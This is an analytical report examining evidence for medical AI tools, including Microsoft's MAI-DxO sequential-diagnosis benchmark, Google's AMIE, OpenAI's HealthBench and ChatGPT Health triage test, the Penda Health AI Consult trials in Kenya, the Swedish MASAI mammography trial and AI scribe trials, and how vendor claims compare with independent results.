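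Companies made such claims before modern language models. In June 2018, Babylon Health, a British company that sold video appointments and a symptom-checking chatbot, announced that its software had scored 81% on questions like those in the exam for trainee general practitioners, which had an average pass mark of 72% over the previous five years. Babylon had assembled the questions itself, partly from published samples, and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which runs the exam, rejected the comparison with its members. Later that year, Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong wrote in *The Lancet* that a related Babylon study gave no convincing evidence that the chatbot would outperform doctors in realistic use. They objected that doctors had typed in the symptoms, although the product was meant for patients. Babylon went public in New York in 2021 at a value of about $4 billion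 and collapsed in 2023, when administrators sold its British business. The collapse was financial and doesn't show how well the chatbot worked.

### Microsoft's simulated cases

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, is a layer of instructions that makes an existing language model work through a case as if it were a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive. The paper lists only Microsoft AI as an affiliation, so its figures are company-reported.

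In this evaluation, the doctor or the software starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a single diagnosis. Earlier evaluations usually provided the whole case at the start. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small language model, acts as gatekeeper. It has the full case, including the diagnosis, and releases a finding only in response to a specific request, such as one for a complete blood count rather than "blood work".

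Many requests were for tests that the published case did not mention. In pilot runs the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, which revealed to the player that the line of inquiry was not worth pursuing. Microsoft then changed the gatekeeper to invent a plausible result without saying it was invented. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight and decided that none had given away the diagnosis. Subtler hints are harder to rule out, because a model that has the diagnosis will invent results that fit it. The doctors could benefit from these hints too, but a player that orders more tests would get more of them.

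A second OpenAI model, o3, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A 4 means the core disease is right and treatment would hardly change, and a score of 4 or higher counts as correct. Physicians at Microsoft regraded 56 of the software's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors', and disagreed with o3's grades on only 5 of the 112. They thought four of those five grades were too strict. This is fairly reassuring, but the best versions of MAI-DxO also used o3, and 56 diagnoses are too few to reveal a small bias in favor of its own output.

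The cost estimate includes $300 for each visit, however many questions the player asks. Another language model assigns each test the billing code that American hospitals use, and the price comes from one large health system's 2023 list. The estimate leaves out how painful or risky a test is and how long the patient waits for the result. It can be used to rank players on the same cases, but not to forecast what a hospital would save.

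MAI-DxO makes one language model play five roles: keeping a ranked list of the most likely diseases, choosing tests, arguing against the leading theory, objecting to expensive tests and checking the output for errors. In one case, a man hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the five roles, the software asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

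### What the 2025 figures compared

The cheapest and the most accurate versions of MAI-DxO were different settings, as the 2025 results show.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist doctors, no references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
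| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The version of Microsoft's software that scored 85.5%, the figure headlines compared with the doctors' 20%, cost about 2.4 times as much per case as the doctors did. The claim that the software was cheaper than doctors applies to a version that scored 79.9%. Microsoft had not shown a version that both scored 85.5% and cost less than doctors.

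Most of the lead over the doctors also came from OpenAI's model, o3, which scored 59 points higher than they did on its own. The most elaborate version of MAI-DxO added 7 points, and the standard version added 3, which could be chance. MAI-DxO helped weaker models more, and its average gain across all the models Microsoft tried was 11 points. With o3, its clearest benefit was the lower cost.

The doctors were at a heavy disadvantage. They could not use search engines, chatbots or other online sources, because a search might have turned up the original cases and their answers. That was a valid concern, but Microsoft could have given them offline textbooks. Seventeen of the 21 were primary care doctors, who in practice would refer patients like these to a specialist. Microsoft also asked them to finish as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Each doctor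 attempted about 36 cases, all from the 56 most recent. The software's figures cover all 304 cases, but it did slightly better on the recent 56, so including the older cases didn't raise its score.

Microsoft had kept those 56 cases hidden during development, partly to check whether the models had simply memorized published cases. According to a caption in the paper, the cases were provably absent from the models' training data because the journal published them later, but the claim in the main text is only that most were published after training ended. Performance did not fall on the hidden cases, which is still good evidence against memorization.

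A more serious limit is that every patient in the set had an illness unusual enough to publish. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. A system that suspects rare diseases too readily would not be penalized for this on the test, but could harm patients in a family doctor's clinic. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* nevertheless presented the results as progress toward that goal. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that research without peer review had become the basis for bold claims that the technology was better than human doctors.

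### The 2026 version

*Science* published a peer-reviewed version in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) described the software as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases; the 2025 ratio was more than four to one. The software's score barely changed, but the doctors' score rose, mainly because Microsoft now also tested doctors who could use textbooks and online references, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports.

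| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, no references | 85.5% | 20% | 66 |
| 2026, journal cases, no references | 83% | 22% | 61 |
| 2026, journal cases, with references | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| 2026, emergency department cases | 80% | 47% | 33 |

The software's lead over doctors fell by 14 points when the doctors could look things up, and it was 33 points, half the 2025 figure, when the patients were more typical. These are all Microsoft's own numbers, so it was clear without outside testing how far the claim depended on the comparator. Generalists with reference books still scored far below the software on the journal cases, and 33 points is still a large difference on ordinary ones.

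The test marked experienced doctors wrong on more than half of typical emergency cases, probably because it measures something other than what emergency doctors do, rather than because emergency care is alarmingly bad. An emergency doctor's main job is to recognize who is in danger, start treatment and decide whether to admit the patient. The final diagnosis may come days later from someone else. Grading emergency doctors against a diagnosis that the hospital reached with more time and more tests penalizes them for leaving work unfinished that is not part of their job.

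EconoTimes and a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, both point out that neither set of doctors included specialists or teams. Hospitals normally send cases like the journal's to specialists. Nori and colleagues themselves asked in 2025 whether software this broad should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital team. The comparison with one generalist is relevant to a remote clinic that has only one, but much less relevant to a teaching hospital.

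Microsoft tried MAI-DxO with models from several companies and got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Сизов, the study's data suggest that stronger underlying models account for much of the improvement. A cost-conscious version scored 81% on the journal cases at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. The company gave no start date.

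### What outsiders can repeat

Microsoft released most of the test. *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) provides the code and instructions for the gatekeeper and the judge, a simple baseline diagnostic program, and five invented cases that anyone may use. Researchers need a license from the journal to use its cases, and they must complete training and sign a data agreement to use a second set drawn from hospital records. The release does not list MAI-DxO's own code. An outside group can therefore run any model on Microsoft's test, which is more than Google allowed with its mammography system in 2020, but it has to rebuild MAI-DxO from the published description to check it.

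In *GraphDx*, the Chinese researchers Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested MAI-DxO to compare it with their own system. They used their own simulator instead of Microsoft's and ran 200 cases adapted from medical exam questions and 200 from real hospital records. With the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, MAI-DxO scored 8.05 out of 10 on the exam cases, higher than DeepSeek-V3 scored with ordinary instructions. This is consistent with Microsoft's claim that the panel of roles improves accuracy across different companies' models.

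The cost result was the opposite of Microsoft's. MAI-DxO ordered an average of $2,460 of tests per exam case, against $1,062 for the same model with ordinary instructions. Part of the explanation may be that Microsoft started with o3, which ordered $7,850 of tests per case, so there was a lot to cut. There is little to cut when a model already orders few tests, and a panel that debates each step may add tests.

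Tan and colleagues also found that MAI-DxO scored only 5.38 with the smaller Llama-3.3, which they call a collapse. Nori and colleagues had reported particularly large gains for weaker models, provided that they were "sufficiently capable", and that condition now looks important. On the hospital records, MAI-DxO's scores were lower and varied widely. Tan and colleagues had little reason to tune the rebuild carefully, since a poor result for MAI-DxO made their own system look better. Microsoft had also developed the original instructions mainly with GPT-4.1. As with the attempts to rebuild Google's eye model, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the method or the rebuild was at fault.

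Google's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), is harder for outsiders to check because Google did not release the model with its main papers. In one of those papers, published in *Nature* in 2025, Daniel McDuff and colleagues gave AMIE 302 complete cases from the same journal series that Microsoft used and had it list ten possible diagnoses for each. The list included the right diagnosis 59% of the time, compared with 34% for doctors working unaided and 44% for doctors who could search the internet and use standard references. Both groups of doctors did better than the 20% that doctors scored on the same kind of case in Microsoft's first study, largely because they were given all the findings and had ten guesses instead of one.

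In a companion paper, Tao Tu and colleagues at Google had actors play patients in text chats with either AMIE or a primary care doctor, and specialists rated AMIE higher on most measures of quality, including empathy. Doctors rarely consult strangers by text, so the format suited AMIE. Both studies were careful, but Google built the system and ran the tests itself, and outsiders could not test it on their own patients' cases.

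OpenAI was more open with HealthBench, which it published in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 doctors wrote the criteria for grading the final reply in each. Each criterion carries points, which can be negative for something harmful. Suppose a reply can earn 10 points for advising the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about medicines, but loses 8 for recommending a dangerous home remedy. A reply that advises calling an ambulance and also recommends the remedy earns 2 of a possible 15 points, or 13%. OpenAI uses its GPT-4.1 model to grade which criteria a reply meets, and found that the model agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

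Because the conversations and criteria are public, anyone can rerun HealthBench on any model and replace GPT-4.1 with another company's grader. This would show whether GPT-4.1 scores its own developer's style more favorably, but not whether the criteria, which OpenAI commissioned, have gaps. HealthBench also reports an average, which a model can raise by explaining common complaints more clearly even if it still gives bad advice in a rare emergency, so finding that kind of failure takes a test designed for it.

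### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health guidance directly to the public. By late February, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai had published a test of it in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the test as the product's first independent safety evaluation.

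The test concerned triage, the decision about how soon a person needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases from 21 areas of medicine. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* explains that three physicians independently rated each case as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency. The researchers presented every case under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied details such as the person's race, gender and access to care, and whether the symptoms were played down.

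ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels of urgency, but it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. The abstract, which University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reproduces, gives the shares that the chatbot rated correctly, 35% of non-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies. These figures appear in a sentence about failures, so a quick reader could mistake them for error rates.

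The chatbot recognized stroke and anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, but it under-rated diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood, and impending respiratory failure. Stroke and anaphylaxis have well-known warning signs, while the other two can look like milder illnesses until late. The 52% error rate therefore depends a good deal on which emergencies the clinicians chose to write about, and it would have been lower with more stroke cases. The test was also smaller than its 960 responses suggest, because they came from 16 versions of each of 60 cases, only some of which were emergencies. The finding that the chatbot misses certain emergencies is solid, but the 52% doesn't estimate how often it does so in everyday use.

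ChatGPT was much more likely to shift toward less urgent advice when symptoms were played down. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7, which would raise a 5% chance of such a shift to about 38%. This may be the study's most useful result for ordinary users, because frightened people and their relatives often play symptoms down. The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender. ChatGPT was inconsistent in directing people to crisis support when cases involved suicidal thoughts.

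The test format could account for part of the 52%. People who use a chatbot can add details over several messages, and a good reply may ask for them. A reply can also give two levels of advice, such as seeing a doctor tomorrow but going to the emergency department if vomiting starts. A grader who has to pick one of four steps will mark that reply wrong for an emergency. But the format cannot easily explain the difference between conditions, because the same four steps applied to the strokes the chatbot recognized and to the ketoacidosis it did not. A useful repeat would keep the same cases, allow a free conversation, and have doctors grade what the person would have done next.

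The test could identify failures but not their causes. A critic quoted in Medical Brief points out that outsiders do not know how OpenAI trained ChatGPT Health or what context it uses. Researchers who could see the inputs to Epic's first sepsis model traced its poor results partly to antibiotic orders. Outsiders cannot trace ChatGPT Health's failures in this way, so they cannot tell whether its trouble with ketoacidosis would be easy to fix or whether it has similar trouble with conditions that the clinicians didn't include.

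### Outside tests that favored the models

Language models have also done well in tests that their developers did not run. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in spring 2026, in which OpenAI's o1 named the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of early emergency department assessments. The better of two comparison doctors did so in 55%. The cases were real and came from the Boston hospital where Microsoft plans its own study, and the model worked from the text of the hospital record instead of a summary edited for a test.

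The study had 76 patients, so the 12-point lead amounts to nine people. The comparison doctors specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. Like Microsoft's emergency test, the study asked for a diagnosis when an emergency doctor's first concern is whether the patient is in danger. It does show that the ability to diagnose from text doesn't depend on polished journal cases, which was a reasonable doubt about the results on the 304 journal cases.

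The study is mostly independent. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) lists 25 authors and names funders including the Macy Foundation and grant programs at Stanford. One author, Eric Horvitz, is Microsoft's chief scientific officer and also an author of the MAI-DxO paper. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, which makes o1. One author with a tie among 25 is a minor concern compared with a paper written entirely by a company's staff, but it means that the two *Science* papers of 2026 are less separate than they first appear.

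Some tests have compared general models with products built for clinicians, which search medical literature or a reference work before answering. In a December 2025 preprint, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues compared two such products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 1,000 items from HealthBench and from MedQA, a public set of exam-style questions. The general models did better, and GPT-5 did best. The result may partly reflect the choice of tests, because OpenAI wrote the HealthBench criteria and developers have had years to train on MedQA. Neither set gives much credit for providing sources that a doctor can open and check, which is the specialist products' main selling point.

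Outside tests have also found weaknesses that a score for the final diagnosis doesn't show. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026 that language models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but poorer at differential diagnosis, which is the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes their main measure, which plots a model's accuracy in five types of reasoning as the corners of a polygon and takes its area. A low score in one type lowers the polygon's area more than it would lower an average. If a model scored 0.9 in four types and 0.3 in the fifth, the average would be 0.78, but the polygon would cover only about 59% of the largest possible one.

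It is unclear whether this counts against MAI-DxO. A weak early list of possible diagnoses can lead to the wrong tests, but MAI-DxO starts with three sentences and reaches the right diagnosis in 83% of cases, so it must usually have kept the right disease under consideration. A weak list is a more direct concern for a chatbot that receives one description of symptoms and answers immediately. There, as the ketoacidosis cases show, the list of dangerous possibilities matters more than the most likely cause.

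The supplement to a 2026 *Nature Medicine* comment tabulates studies that compared language models with doctors. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) finds that the best models match or beat clinicians on selected diagnostic and treatment decisions, mostly in simulated cases, and that this does not establish safety or effectiveness in patient care. Company and outside tests now point in the same direction on diagnosis. Their results differ more on urgent advice to the public, which companies have less often featured in their headline comparisons.

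### When the model changes

Epic sold the first version of its sepsis model for years, so researchers had time to test it while hospitals were still using it. Language models change much faster. OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, and the *Science* study of it appeared about a year and a half later, when Microsoft was already building on GPT-5. In Microsoft's 2025 test, GPT-4o was 49% accurate and o3 was 79% accurate on the same cases. Even a flawless outside test of GPT-4o from 2024 could therefore have been of very little use to a hospital choosing a model in 2026.

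An old result may understate or overstate how well the current product performs. Diagnostic accuracy on hard cases has mostly risen with each generation, but the urgency of a chatbot's advice depends on a balance that the developer can shift in either direction, like the alert threshold in a sepsis model. ChatGPT Health told too many people with minor complaints to seek care quickly. If OpenAI corrected that by making the replies calmer in general, the chatbot might miss more emergencies, even with a more capable model. The Mount Sinai figure may be out of date, but only repeating the test would show whether it has risen or fallen.

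A company's favorable results also go out of date. Microsoft's 83% applies to specific OpenAI models and instructions, and a customer who ran MAI-DxO with a cheaper model might get results closer to what Tan and colleagues saw with Llama-3.3. The added layer can help less as models improve. It added 11 points on average in 2025 but only 3 with o3. A hospital might eventually find that the newest model with ordinary instructions does just as well, which would make Microsoft's product unnecessary even if its accuracy claim was right.

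Scores can become less comparable over time even if the test's design stays the same. Microsoft's gatekeeper and judge are themselves language models, and OpenAI may withdraw them. If a newer judge is more lenient, every system will seem to improve. Cases can also become less useful, because journal articles that were new to o3 in 2025 may be in the training data of its successors. The HealthBench conversations are public, and the Mount Sinai cases will be of little use for retesting if developers train on them. Researchers can reduce these problems by recording which versions of the graders and chatbot they used, and by keeping some cases private.

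Simulated cases have the large advantage of being easy to rerun. A university team could put 60 new cases through a chatbot each time its developer announced an update, and publish the results within days. A trial with patients, such as OpenAI's work with Penda Health in Kenya, takes months, and its result applies to whichever version the clinics were using.

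## Trials and field studies with real patients

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. In 2025 researchers ran two large studies of nearly the same AI tool there, four days apart. In the earlier study, funded by OpenAI, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors. In the later one, a randomized trial funded by the Gates Foundation, about as many patients did badly with the tool as without it. The clinics and the software barely changed, so most of the difference in results comes from what the researchers measured.

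### One tool, two studies

Patients at Penda mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. They treat everything from infant fevers to high blood pressure, often with nobody senior to ask. Penda built AI Consult to check their work. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the electronic record, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and displays a color. Green means no concern, and yellow means advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, with or without changes. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of a patient with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anemia, which the officer added to the diagnosis after an alert.

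*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers the period when Penda first gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned officers again. Both studies randomized officers rather than patients because an officer can't easily switch between working with and without the tool.

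| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 30 to April 18, 2025 | April 22 to July 16, 2025 |
| Model behind the tool | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | GPT-4o, May 2025 version |
| Size | 106 clinicians, 15 clinics, about 39,600 visits | 103 clinicians, 16 clinics, 9,691 patients |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, and feedback on how each clinician compared with colleagues | No added incentives |
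| Main outcome | Errors visible in the written record (surrogate outcome) | Treatment failure within 14 days (patient outcome) |
| Judges | 108 doctors selected by OpenAI, 29 of them from Kenya | Six family doctors practicing in Kenya |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Failure in 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their tables add up to 39,579. OpenAI's announcement lists 20,859 visits in the group with the tool, while the paper lists 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits. The error doesn't affect the results.

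Neither study is fully independent of the people who built the tool. Ten of the 2025 study's 18 authors worked at Penda and seven at OpenAI. Three of the trial's 15 authors, Robert Korom, Sarah Kiptinness and Najib Adan, worked at Penda and had also worked on the 2025 study. Korom and Kiptinness hold stock options in Penda. Penda staff helped extract the trial's records, but researchers from outside Penda did the statistical analysis, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design, analysis or publication. The trial is therefore close to independent of OpenAI but only partly independent of Penda. PATH isn't neutral either, because its chief AI officer, Bilal Mateen, is the trial's senior author and, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to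 clinicians* (2026), is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world.

### What OpenAI and Penda measured

In the 2025 study, doctors read the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The published reductions imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, and diagnostic errors in about 35% without it and 29% with it. These high rates reflect a broad definition of error. For example, a doctor could mark down a treatment plan because the officer had not recorded any advice to the patient.

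The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.22 and 0.29. But random disagreement among judges who don't know which group each case came from usually hides a difference rather than creating one, so this is not a strong reason to doubt the result.

A more serious problem is that the doctors judged care only from the written record. AI Consult leads officers to write more, and by the end of the study their notes ran to about 600 characters, compared with 490 for colleagues without it. An officer who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer would appear not to have asked it. Some of the improvement, especially the 32% drop in history-taking errors, may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The benefit was even larger when OpenAI's own models used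 the same scoring form, with a 22% drop in treatment errors in GPT-4.1's ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that a language model may give higher ratings to notes written with another model's coaching.

The benefit also depended on how actively Penda encouraged officers to use the tool. In the first month, officers left red alerts unresolved about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts, and the reduction in treatment errors was 4%, which could be chance. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached officers weekly and told them how they ranked against their peers. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits, while the rate among officers without the tool stayed at 40%.

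When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 39% of patients answered. OpenAI reported this result in its announcement and did not claim that patients got better faster. It also mentioned that Penda was already running a trial with PATH.

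### What the trial found

In the trial, treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing each patient's group, and two doctors independently judged each reported event. They counted 102 failures among 4,693 patients treated with the tool and 94 among 4,654 treated without it.

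After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a small harm.

There were slightly more failures with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the patients treated with the tool and only 9% of the others. If patients at a clinic like that did worse for unrelated reasons, the raw count would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment is sensible, but with only 196 failures, the estimated 23% reduction in odds depends heavily on a statistical model. Michigan Public's account, which comes from NPR, describes it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the number of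 failures was higher with the tool.

OpenAI's claim about errors in written records did hold up in a test with different judges and a different funder. The six doctors rated 2,000 records, and with the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

The records still may not show what patients received, because the software let officers copy its suggestions into the notes. The doctors may sometimes have been grading GPT-4o's plan rather than the officer's. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in specific actions. Among patients with a fever, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. Some of these groups were small, but if treatment had improved as much as the notes did, at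 least a few of the measures should have clearly improved.

As some companies do, the University of Birmingham researchers put the favorable secondary result in the headline of their announcement, NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The headline omits the main result, which the text states plainly.

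### What benefit the trial could have missed

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The 2025 study gave little reason to expect an effect that large. If every treatment failure results from a treatment error, and all such errors are equally dangerous, then with errors in 57% of visits and failures in 2%, about one error in 28 leads to a failure. The tool prevented about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits, which at that rate would lower the failure rate from 2% to 1.75%.

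The table gives rough calculations based on the trial's own planning assumptions about how much patients of the same officer resemble one another.

| True failure rate with the tool (2% without it) | Chance that a trial this size would detect the difference | Patients needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 90% | 7,000 |
| 1.5% | about 30% | 32,000 |
| 1.75% | about 10% | 140,000 |

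Even if OpenAI's error figures were exactly right, a trial of this size would most likely have found no significant effect on patients, so the trial does not contradict the 2025 study. Mateen told NPR that about 139,000 patients would be needed, which is close to the figure in the last row. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost.

The calculation assumes that the errors the tool prevents are no more dangerous than average, but red alerts target serious problems, so the true benefit could be larger. Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Model fees were 4 cents per patient, so by that estimate each failure avoided would cost $8, excluding the cost of building the software and training staff. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, though the researchers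 looked for this only after the trial. A health system might reasonably adopt something this cheap without proof that it works, provided it is safe. The trial found no sign of harm. In the group with the tool, 14 patients were hospitalized or died, compared with 17 in the other group, but those numbers are too small to rule out a rare harm.

Two features of the trial could have hidden part of a real benefit. First, the officers without the tool had probably learned from it. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, with new group assignments, so unless Penda had replaced much of its staff, some of those now working without the tool must have used it that spring. In the earlier study, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests that they were learning to avoid mistakes before the software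 caught them. Second, Penda regularly audits its officers' work, so the comparison group was already receiving better supervision than many clinics provide.

Another weakness is that the researchers lost contact with 61 patients treated with the tool and 29 treated without it, which could have made the tool look better or worse. These patients are a small share of the total, but the difference of 32 is large compared with the number of failures, about 100 in each group.

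### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest trial evidence for a commercial medical AI product comes from Swedish breast screening. Lund University led the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial, with funding from the Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies. The trial tested ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, which *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies as version 1.7.0.

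Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, the AI system Transpara marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists had 44% less reading work in the Transpara group than in the standard group and found 29% more cancers.

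Finding more cancers at screening is only useful if it prevents worse ones later. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

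They designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that standard. A hospital can cut reading work by almost half with reasonable confidence that it isn't missing many more cancers, which helps where radiologists are scarce. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance.

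ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) nonetheless has a "12% reduction" in its headline, and Lund University also reports 12% fewer interval cancers. Both add that fewer of these cancers were invasive, large or aggressive. Those differences all favored AI (75 against 89 invasive cancers, and 43 against 59 of the more aggressive subtypes), but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively. ScreenPoint Medical had earlier advertised that radiologists could find up to 45% of interval cancers sooner with Transpara, and a 45% reduction lies outside the trial's confidence interval. The comparison is a little unfair, since the claim was for the best case and the radiologists in the trial were also doing much less reading.

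The share of cancers found at screening, the trial's measure of sensitivity, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with no change in specificity. The published figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, an increase of 76, while cancers found between screenings (interval cancers) fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may still help. Others may never have caused trouble, in which case the women had unnecessary treatment. The gain in sensitivity is real, but about two thirds of it would have appeared even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, because finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity by itself. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but only longer follow-up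 can show how many lives, if any, the change saves.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. The use of only one type of machine is a particular concern because Mia had trouble with Hologic images in Scotland.

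### Software that writes doctors' notes

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Vendors market them mainly as a way to save time. When Microsoft launched Dragon Copilot in March 2025, it advertised that doctors using its scribe, DAX, saved five minutes per visit, based on a survey of users.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, which helped pay for it. The researchers assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use DAX, use a competitor called Nabla or work as usual for two months. They used the record system's logs to measure how long the doctors spent writing notes. The Nabla group cut that time by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The DAX group cut it by 1.7%, which was not statistically significant.

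EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* reports savings of 23 seconds per note for Nabla and 5 seconds for DAX. If 23 seconds is 9.5% of the time, a note took about four minutes to write without the tool, so DAX could not have saved these doctors five minutes per note. The survey may have covered other work, such as finishing records in the evening, and people also tend to overestimate the time saved by a tool they like.

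Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, but the trial averaged the time saved over all visits. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where doctors used it, it saved a bit more than a minute in each of those. That is the most generous estimate, since doctors probably chose the visits where a scribe would help most.

Nabla's *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025) reports the 9.5% accurately and points out that only Nabla achieved a significant saving. This does not establish that Nabla is better than DAX, because the two confidence intervals overlap substantially and the trial compared each product with usual practice. The company also omits how seldom doctors used its product and that they "occasionally" noticed clinically significant inaccuracies in its notes, as they did with DAX. Doctors in both groups reported less exhaustion, but they knew they had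 been given the software, and the researchers want larger trials to confirm the finding.

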